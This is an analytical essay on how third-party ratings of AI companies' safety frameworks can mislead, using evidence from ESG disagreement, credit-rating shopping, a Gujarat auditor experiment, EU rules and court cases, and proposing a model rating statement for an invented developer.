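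Suppose two invented developers, Alder and Birch, have only two scores each. Alder has 70 for its capability thresholds and 30 for its governance. Birch has 40 and 50. If the two subjects count equally, Alder wins:

Alder: 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 30 = 50

Birch: 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 50 = 45

If governance counts for three quarters, Birch wins:

Alder: 0.25 × 70 + 0.75 × 30 = 40

Birch: 0.25 × 40 + 0.75 × 50 = 47.5

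The two companies tie when governance counts for 60% of the grade. A rater could defend a higher or lower weight, and that choice determines which company comes out ahead, even though neither has changed its framework.

The order at the top of SaferAI's table also depends on the weights. In the revised edition, each of the four dimensions counts for a quarter, and Anthropic leads OpenAI by 34% to 33%. Anthropic scores higher on governance and risk treatment, and OpenAI on the other two. If governance and risk treatment counted for 20% each and the other two for 30% each, OpenAI would lead by 32.6% to 32.1%. Nothing in the frameworks shows which weights are right, so it would be a mistake to say that SaferAI found Anthropic's framework better than OpenAI's.

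Some comparisons don't depend on these weights. OpenAI scores higher than Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI in all four dimensions, so it would stay ahead of them however SaferAI weighted the dimensions. Readers can quickly check this for any two companies if the rater publishes the separate scores. Even these comparisons could change with another rater, who might have given the companies different scores.

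### Who pays for the rating

Berg and colleagues studied ESG ratings paid for by investors, not by the rated companies, so the disagreement they measured can't be the result of companies paying for better grades. When the rated party does pay, a rater may also be generous to keep a client, and the client may shop around for the most generous rater.

A change at Standard & Poor's helps to separate the effect of who pays from other influences on ratings. Until 1974 the agency charged the investors who read its bond ratings. It then began charging the companies that issued the bonds, as Moody's already did. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's before the change, but afterwards its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise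 came in bonds where the agency had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring in higher fees.

Shopping can inflate published grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose a developer deserves 50 and can ask three raters for a private score. Each rater is equally likely to say 40, 50 or 60, so none is biased. If the developer publishes only the highest score, there is a 19 in 27 chance that it will be 60, a 7 in 27 chance that it will be 50, and a 1 in 27 chance that it will be 40. On average it will publish:

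(19 × 60 + 7 × 50 + 1 × 40) ÷ 27 ≈ 56.7

The extra 6.7 points come from the developer's choice among ratings. If the raters always agreed, the developer would gain nothing by choosing. Vasiliki Skreta and Laura Veldkamp made a similar argument about finance in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009). Complicated investments are harder to rate, so honest agencies disagree more about them and issuers gain more by choosing among their ratings. Safety frameworks are new, complicated and open to many interpretations, so developers could easily shop for favorable ratings of them.

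The worst ratings inflation came in structured finance, where banks pool loans or bonds and sell slices with different levels of risk. The sponsor of such a deal usually earns more when a larger slice is rated AAA. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Yongjun Tang examined 916 collateralized debt obligations, a type of structured finance deal, and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA slice than its main model supported. Deals with bigger adjustments to the model's result later suffered worse downgrades.

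Griffin and Tang couldn't observe why analysts made these adjustments, and analysts may have believed that the model was too strict. But the adjustments were largest where the model allowed the smallest AAA slices, and other likely explanations didn't account for them well. In *The Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), Efraim Benmelech and Jennifer Dlugosz found evidence consistent with ratings shopping. Slices rated by only one agency were more likely to be downgraded later than those rated by several, as one would expect if issuers had sometimes picked the most favourable agency.

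Similar worries exist about private credit, meaning loans made directly to companies by investment funds and other non-bank lenders. American insurers buy a lot of this debt, often with a rating that only the parties to the deal can see. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body through which US state regulators coordinate, found that a sample of these private ratings averaged nearly three notches higher than its own analysts' assessments. Those analysts could be too strict, so the gap doesn't directly measure how inflated the ratings are. In 2025, the Bank for International Settlements also warned that smaller agencies might be producing inflated ratings of insurers' private credit.

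Private credit is particularly awkward because the buyer may want a high rating too. An insurer has to hold less capital against debt with a better rating, so it has less reason than an ordinary investor to complain about a generous one. A company that has already decided to buy an AI model might likewise have less reason to complain about a generous safety grade.

None of the main graders of safety frameworks charges developers for its grades, so there is no direct evidence that AI raters inflate grades for money. But paid assessment could soon become common, because Illinois will require audits from 2028 and the White House accord calls for external auditors. If developers can choose and pay their own auditors, readers will have good reason, given the record of credit ratings, to ask how many other firms a developer approached first.

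### Changing who picked the auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose business.

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different system. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), they describe a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half kept the old arrangement. For the other half, the researchers made several changes together:

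- They assigned auditors to plants at random, so plants couldn't choose.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For particulates, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but 59% did according to the repeat measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

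The plants' emissions also fell by about 0.2 standard deviations compared with those of plants under the old system, mainly because the worst polluters cut back. The auditors had no better equipment or expertise than before, but they no longer depended on the plants for their fees and knew that somebody might check their work.

Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A policymaker who copied only the random assignment might not achieve the full 80%.

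Random assignment and central payment could easily work for raters who never visit an AI company. A public body could collect a fee from every large developer, keep a list of qualified raters and draw one at random for each framework. Developers could then no longer shop for a lenient rater, and would find it harder to reward a generous one with repeat business. With about a dozen developers and few experts, the draw would need to exclude anyone who holds shares in the company or has a job offer from it.

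Repeat checks are much harder to carry over. A second rater could grade the same framework without seeing the first rater's scores, and a large difference would be useful to know. But in Gujarat the second person went back to the chimney and measured again. Two desk raters who read the same inaccurate questionnaire answer could agree perfectly and both be wrong, and paying them a bonus for accuracy would only reward them for agreeing. To reproduce the most valuable part of the experiment, somebody would have to compare at least a random sample of the answers with the developer's own records.

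Pollution also fell in a place where a regulator received the reports and could penalise the plants. An AI rater whose reports go only to the public has less power, so more honest grades might do less to change developers' behaviour.

### Causes, clients and access

Raters that take no fees from AI developers still need funding, and they usually have views about what companies should do. The clearest case is the Future of Life Institute, which got much of its wealth from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The gift was nominally worth about $665 million at the time, so the institute has little need to please the companies it grades.

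It is also an advocacy group that supports binding regulation and organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. These aims affect its grades. The December 2025 report attributed Anthropic's lead partly to the company's support for state laws such as California's SB 53, and advised OpenAI and Google DeepMind to reduce their lobbying against state rules on AI safety.

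The institute also has personal ties to companies in the index. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave it $10 million for research grants in 2015. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded the institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Anthropic ranks first in the index and xAI got an F in the latest edition, so it is hard to tell from the grades whether these ties influence them. The institute's main protection against bias is that outside reviewers give the grades. It says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, but acknowledges that their backgrounds inevitably influence their judgement.

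SaferAI is also a nonprofit, but it grades companies by its own standard, so it has some stake in people accepting its approach. It disclosed that it advised G42, so readers can discount that company's third place, though they can't tell how much of the score came from the advice. They can still compare the passages SaferAI quotes from G42 with those from a company that got no help.

METR doesn't give frameworks an overall grade, but its counts and reviews influence what other people think of them. It is funded by donations, including $17 million through the Audacious Project, a philanthropic programme. It doesn't take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it has accepted free model access and usage credits from them. Its founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI.

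METR depends on AI companies mainly for access. A company can deny it access next time or refuse to approve a report, though METR also evaluates some models without the developer's involvement. METR may also be more inclined to see safety frameworks as worthwhile because it originally proposed them.

An unpaid rater can be too harsh as well as too generous. A group that campaigns for regulation may benefit if companies look bad, while one that needs access to them may benefit from staying on good terms. Readers can partly correct for both incentives if they know about them, so it would help if every rating came with a short statement of the rater's main donors, its policy positions, any work for the companies it rates, and any right those companies have to review the text.

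### What the EU requires of ESG raters

The European Union has turned some of these ideas into law for ESG ratings. Regulation 2024/3005, which has applied since July 2026, requires most commercial providers of ESG ratings in the EU to get authorisation from the European Securities and Markets Authority. The authority can fine them up to 10% of their annual turnover for breaking the rules.

Providers must publish the main features of their methods, including their data sources. They must state whether a rating concerns financial risks to the company, the company's effects on the world, or both. Having that information next to the rating would help someone who saw Sustainalytics' "High" label on Anthropic. If a provider combines environmental, social and governance scores into one, it must also disclose how much each counts.

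The regulation doesn't tell providers which method to use, so two authorised raters can still disagree about the same company. But a reader can find out whether scope or weights caused the disagreement. Differences in measurement, which were the largest source of disagreement in the ESG study, are harder to identify from a summary of methods.

The rules also bar a provider from selling consulting to investors or companies, issuing credit ratings, or carrying out audits through the same legal entity that issues its ratings. A separate entity may still belong to the same group, so this reduces the conflict of interest without removing it.

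The regulation is a useful model for a voluntary code, although it wasn't written for AI safety frameworks and exempts ratings that nonprofits publish for non-commercial purposes. SaferAI already publishes its criteria and weights, but under similar rules it would have to move any advice to companies like G42 into a separate organisation. The Future of Life Institute would find the rule on weights harder to follow, because each of its reviewers chooses their own. It could ask reviewers to write down how much each indicator will count before they see the evidence, then publish the range of weights without naming anyone.

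## What a rating may claim, and whether readers heed its limits

Rules like the EU's require raters to publish more about their methods, on the assumption that readers will use the information. A reviewer who works only from documents can reasonably publish a grade with a warning about what nobody checked if readers take the warning into account, but the warning helps the rater more than readers if they remember only the grade.

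### Readers who have read the warning

Accountants' reports are a good place to look for evidence, because a limited assurance report has to warn readers that the accountant did less work. In *Managing Expectations*, Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to that warning. Their participants were 110 experienced auditors and 117 MBA students standing in for ordinary investors. Everyone read about a fictional electronics company's use of fresh water, and then read an auditor's report on the company's figures. About half saw a report that gave reasonable assurance, and the others saw one that gave limited assurance and explained that the auditor's work was substantially narrower.

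Participants then rated, from 1 to 11, how confident they were that the information was fairly stated, accurate and complete. The averages were:

| Group | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students did distinguish between the two levels, as readers had in earlier experiments that Bhaskar and colleagues cite. But their confidence fell only about half as much as the auditors' did:

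0.89 ÷ 1.72 ≈ 52%

The two groups had nearly the same confidence in reasonable assurance, so the students' mistake, if it was one, was to trust limited assurance too much. The researchers use the auditors as a benchmark but don't claim that the auditors' answers were correct. The evidence that the groups reacted differently is also fairly weak, with a p-value of 0.042 on a one-tailed test, or about 0.08 on the more common two-tailed test. KPMG, which sells assurance, helped fund the research.

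The students in the experiment had to answer questions about the auditor's report correctly before they could continue, so they all knew which level of assurance it gave. People who see an AI company's grade in a headline don't have to show that they understand the method. The results therefore suggest that even people who have read a warning may not lower their confidence enough, but the experiment didn't measure how many people would read one if they didn't have to.

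Nobody in the experiment saw a letter grade, either. Readers might heed the warning even less if they also saw a grade, because a grade is simpler to remember. Researchers could test this by showing several groups the same AI safety grade, with the warning in a footnote, beside the grade or missing, and asking how likely they think the company is to keep its promises.

### When a disclosure makes advice worse

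A rater's warning can also affect the rater. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore describe an experiment in which students estimated the value of coins in a jar. The estimators saw the jar briefly from a distance, and advisers who could examine it more closely suggested a figure. Estimators earned more if they were accurate, but some advisers earned more if the estimators guessed too high.

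When these advisers knew that the estimators would learn about the conflict, they suggested even higher figures. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the extra exaggeration. They were less accurate and earned less than estimators who did not know about the conflict. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the estimators to discount their advice, or because they felt that estimators who had been warned were responsible for any mistake.

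The advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to protect, so the effect could be smaller for a rater that publishes under its own name every six months. Most raters of safety frameworks also have no direct financial stake in a high or low grade. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that disclosing a conflict of interest fixes it. A rater that has warned readers it checked nothing could also feel free to give a more confident grade than it otherwise would.

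### What news reports kept from the AI Safety Index

The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index is fairly open about its limits. The Future of Life Institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and warns that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm AI does.

The news reports compared here included few of these qualifications. The news agency AFP kept the most. Its story, published on NDTV and in Digital Journal as *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026), explained that the reviewers used public data and information from the companies, named companies that had not answered the questionnaire, and included Mistral's objection to the method. A careful reader could infer that some of the evidence came from the companies themselves. But AFP didn't mention that the institute had been unable to verify this information, or give the cutoff date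 for the evidence.

The South Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun reported the grades and listed the six domains but mentioned none of the rating's limits (민, 2026, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴*). The article took a quotation from Axios, which had cautioned its own readers about the institute's campaigning and the reviewers' shared concerns. The Korean article omitted that caution and described the institute as a nonprofit research body.

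WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) called the index a "third-party review" and mentioned no limits. The text is a few sentences introducing a radio interview, so listeners may have heard more. "Third-party" is accurate because the institute is independent of the companies, but readers could easily think it means that someone had inspected the companies.

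AFP, Seoul Shinmun, WBUR and Axios are too small a sample to show how the press in general treats the index, and nobody chose them systematically. Their coverage also can't show what readers understood. The most important qualification missing from AFP, Seoul Shinmun and WBUR alike is that the institute had to take official reports as truthful.

The journalists are not entirely to blame, because a reporter on a deadline could read the index's whole opening summary without seeing the admission about verification. The summary includes the grades, the cut-off date and the reviewers' freedom to choose weights, but the admission comes on page 14.

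A grade's meaning can also change as people repeat it. Krishan, a journalist with his own newsletter, began an article by saying that, according to the experts, Anthropic was "the safest AI company in the world". He was setting up a contrast with the company's military work, and he put "safest" in quotation marks in his headline. But the reviewers had given Anthropic the best of nine mediocre grades for the practices they could see, and had not found that its models were less likely than other companies' to cause harm.

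### Two court cases about opinions

Raters often describe their grades as opinions, which can sound like a way to avoid responsibility. Courts have had to decide what someone who gives an opinion implies about its basis. Two cases are particularly useful, although neither concerned AI or a nonprofit's scorecard.

*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) was a US Supreme Court case about a company that provided pharmacy services to nursing homes. When Omnicare sold shares to the public, it said it believed its contracts complied with the law. The US government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Investors sued, claiming among other things that a lawyer had warned Omnicare about one of the contracts.

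The court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if it omits important facts about how it looked into the matter or what it knew, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would understand from the opinion, read fairly and in context. For example, investors would expect a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful to have consulted a lawyer. The court didn't decide whether Omnicare had misled anyone, and sent the case back for a lower court to apply the rule.

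The decision interprets section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the documents companies file when they offer securities to the public. The decision doesn't require anyone to disclose every fact that counts against an opinion, and it treats hedges and disclaimers as part of the opinion's context. Courts have used its reasoning elsewhere in securities law, but it doesn't make a rater liable for a poorly supported grade of an AI company. It still works well as a standard of honesty for such grades. A reader who sees a B for "implementation" will probably assume that the rater has some evidence of implementation beyond the company's own answer.

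The second case began in 2006, when the bank ABN Amro created a financial product. Investors bet up to 15 times the money they had put in on two indices that tracked the cost of insuring against corporate defaults. After losses, the product could increase its stake to try to recover them. ABN Amro paid Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate the product and wanted an AAA.

Jagot (2012), in *Bathurst Regional Council v Local Government Financial Services Pty Ltd (No 5)*, explains how the product got its AAA rating. To earn it, the product had to fail in less than 0.728% of computer simulations. The result depended heavily on volatility, meaning how sharply the indices were likely to move. S&P first wanted to assume 35%, as it had for another product based on the same indices. ABN Amro then told S&P in writing, five times, that the indices' average volatility had been 15%, when it had been about 28%.

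S&P believed the bank and used 15%. It could easily have calculated the figure itself, and the judge found that a reasonably competent agency would have done so. Without the error, S&P would have had no rational basis for an AAA rating. S&P also assumed that an unfavourable market condition would last one year, although it knew that the product would miss the AAA standard if the condition lasted two.

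About a dozen local councils in New South Wales bought the notes and lost around 90% of their money. Jagot ruled in their favour and, according to Mondo Visione's *Federal Court of Australia issues landmark judgment against S&P and ABN Amro*, held that the rating was misleading and deceptive and involved negligent misrepresentation. By rating the notes AAA, S&P had told investors that it thought the notes' ability to meet their obligations was "extremely strong", and that it had formed this opinion on reasonable grounds and with reasonable care. It had done neither, and the court held that S&P knew this.

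Three appeal judges unanimously upheld the decision in 2014. According to Jones Day's *Rating Agency Liability to Investors Upheld by Australian Federal Court of Appeals* (2014), they held that S&P had to take reasonable care in forming its opinion and have reasonable grounds for it. S&P owed this duty to investors in these notes, even though it didn't know their names, because it knew they were likely to rely on the rating and they couldn't check it themselves. On the negligence claim, the court made S&P, ABN Amro and the firm that sold the councils the notes each responsible for a third of the councils' losses.

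S&P's published disclaimers didn't address the point in dispute. According to Mondaq's *Rating agency's duty of care to investors upheld in Australia*, S&P had written that its rating was not investment or financial advice. The court agreed, but treated the rating as an expert opinion for which investors could still expect S&P to have reasonable grounds. The disclaimer in another S&P document also failed to cover the implied claim that S&P had taken care.

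The ruling applies Australian law to a very complicated product that investors couldn't assess for themselves. CMS's *Financial lines* suggests that sophisticated claimants, or buyers of a simpler product, would find it much harder to establish a duty of care. *S&P court loss in Australia unlikely to spark rival claims*, published by Risk.net, reported that lawyers expected the ruling to matter in Australia and other common-law countries but not in the United States. A free scorecard for the general public is even less like the rating in that case, since its publisher may not know who will rely on it or what they could lose.

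S&P's failure was to accept an important number that it could easily have checked. The case doesn't show that using information from the rated party is careless in itself. By the same reasoning, a reviewer should compare an AI company's account of its framework with the text, and its answers with earlier answers and public records. A desk reviewer can't easily check when a company tested its models, but can tell readers that. A general statement that the grade is "only an opinion" doesn't replace either the checks or the disclosure.

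### What a desk review can support

Claims about safety frameworks range from statements about a document to statements about the world. These claims need very different kinds of evidence, as the table shows.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Can a desk review support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The framework names a capability threshold | The text, with its version and date | Yes |
| The threshold is clear enough for outsiders to apply | The text and a published standard; ideally, separate readers who reach the same result | Yes, as a judgement |
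| One framework makes firmer commitments than another | Both texts, scored on the same criteria, with a result that doesn't depend on narrow choices of weight | Yes, as a judgement |
| The developer says it tests models before internal use | A dated statement from the developer | Yes |
| The developer tested a particular model before internal use | Test logs and system records of when staff first used the model | Not from the developer's statement alone |
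| The developer follows its framework | Records covering each important commitment, a complete list of models, interviews, and checks over a period | No |
| The framework would keep risk acceptably low if followed | Evidence that the tests reveal dangerous abilities, the thresholds are low enough and the safeguards work | Only a tentative opinion |
| The model is safe | A definition of acceptable risk, evidence about the model and its safeguards, and evidence about how people will use it | No |

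Raters can sometimes correct an entry just by saying who made the claim. The index's entry for Anthropic's framework, "substantially implemented", would be accurate if it read "Anthropic says it has substantially implemented its framework".

A desk review is better at finding broken promises than at confirming kept ones. If a company promises to publish test results with every model and releases one without them, anyone can see the breach. If it publishes them every time, it has kept that promise but may have broken others that outsiders can't observe. A rater can therefore report from public evidence that it found two breaches. It can also report that it found none, if it explains where it looked, but it shouldn't restate this as "the company complies".

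Most audits can't establish the claim in the last row either. Tests can miss something, and whether the remaining risk is acceptable is partly a question of values, so even full access to the developer's files wouldn't settle it.

### A model rating statement

The following statement is for an invented developer, Larkspur AI. The rater has read the framework and asked some questions, but has had no access to the company's records.

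> Version 2.1 of Larkspur's safety framework, dated 4 March 2027, receives a B for its commitments to test models before internal use. The grade applies to the published text, not to the company or its models. The rater could not assess whether Larkspur keeps these commitments. A B means that the text specifies which models Larkspur will test, when it will test them and what follows a bad result, with minor gaps. Two reviewers separately scored the text on eight published criteria with equal weights. Both gave it a B overall but disagreed on two criteria. They used the framework, the previous version and Larkspur's answers to twelve questions. The answers are published with this rating and did not affect the grade. The reviewers had no access to staff, unreleased models or internal records, and Larkspur declined to provide dated test logs. They stopped collecting evidence on 30 April 2027,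 and the rating expires on 31 October 2027. Larkspur paid nothing. It could correct factual errors in a draft but could not change the grade. The rater's largest donor campaigns for compulsory audits. The rater did not check whether Larkspur ran the tests, whether it ran them before staff used its models, or whether they would reveal a dangerous ability. It will regrade the text if Larkspur changes it. It will reconsider its finding on whether Larkspur keeps its commitments if Larkspur provides its logs, a regulator or court makes a relevant finding, or an incident reveals how Larkspur tested a model.

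The most important limit is in the first two sentences because many people won't read further. A journalist could still quote the B and leave out the rest, but would have to cut the limit from the middle of the result, whereas a limit on page 14 could be missed by someone who stopped reading earlier. The list of unchecked matters is specific because S&P's disclaimers failed by being too general, and readers wouldn't learn from "This is not advice" that the dates of the tests are unknown.

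The expiry date also has a parallel in the Australian case. When S&P rated one version of the notes AAA in September 2006, its calculations were a month old and the market had changed. Jagot found that the notes would have missed the AAA standard if S&P had used the current figure, even with its other optimistic assumptions. An AI company can replace its framework or its best model just as quickly.

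Nobody has tested whether a statement like this would work. The MBA students' responses suggest that some readers would still trust Larkspur too much after reading all of it. But the statement would let careful readers judge how much they can conclude from the B, and would make it harder for Larkspur to advertise the grade as proof of good conduct.

### One letter, several scores or no score

A single letter grade is easy to report and compare, and a company can't hide a bad result among several better ones. These are advantages if the purpose is to put pressure on companies. The main disadvantage is that the letter mixes the company's practice, its disclosure and the rater's certainty, as the F's for silent companies show.

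Separate scores keep these apart, but only if people see them. AFP, Seoul Shinmun and WBUR all focused on the index's overall grade. None gave any company's grade in a particular domain, although AFP reported that no company had earned an A in any domain. A rater who thinks the separate scores are more informative should therefore consider not publishing an overall one. Readers may still combine the scores, but they will have to decide which ones matter to them.

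"Not assessable" is the most accurate result when a rater has no useful evidence, and it makes the gap visible to readers. The Future of Life Institute explains that it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. It instead assesses how they evaluate cybersecurity risks, which is a reasonable substitute. But readers of the grades can't see that the original question went unanswered, as they could if the grades included a line marked "protection against model theft: not assessable".

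The objection is that companies would rather have a blank than an F, so they would disclose less. One answer is to show how much the missing evidence could matter. Suppose an invented developer scores 2.0, a C, in five of six domains, and there is no evidence for the sixth. On the index's scale, where an F is 0 and an A+ is 4.3, its average must lie between:

(5 × 2.0 + 0) ÷ 6 ≈ 1.67

(5 × 2.0 + 4.3) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.38

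By the index's apparent rounding rule, that is anywhere from a D+ to a C+. If the rater leaves out the missing domain, the developer gets a C and has no reason to provide the evidence unless it expects to do better than a C. If the rater counts the domain as an F, the developer gets a D+, which looks like a finding about its conduct. Reporting the range from D+ to C+ is more honest than either, and a rater who wants to keep pressing companies for evidence can rank them by the lower end. A company with good practices could then raise its rank by providing evidence of them.

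A simpler solution is to grade disclosure separately. A company that refused to answer could get an F for disclosure and "not assessable" for conduct. The F would still be embarrassing, and it would be for something the rater had observed. The text of the framework could have its own letter grade, since anyone can check it. If every company were then rated "not assessable" on whether it keeps its promises, that would accurately reflect what outsiders know.
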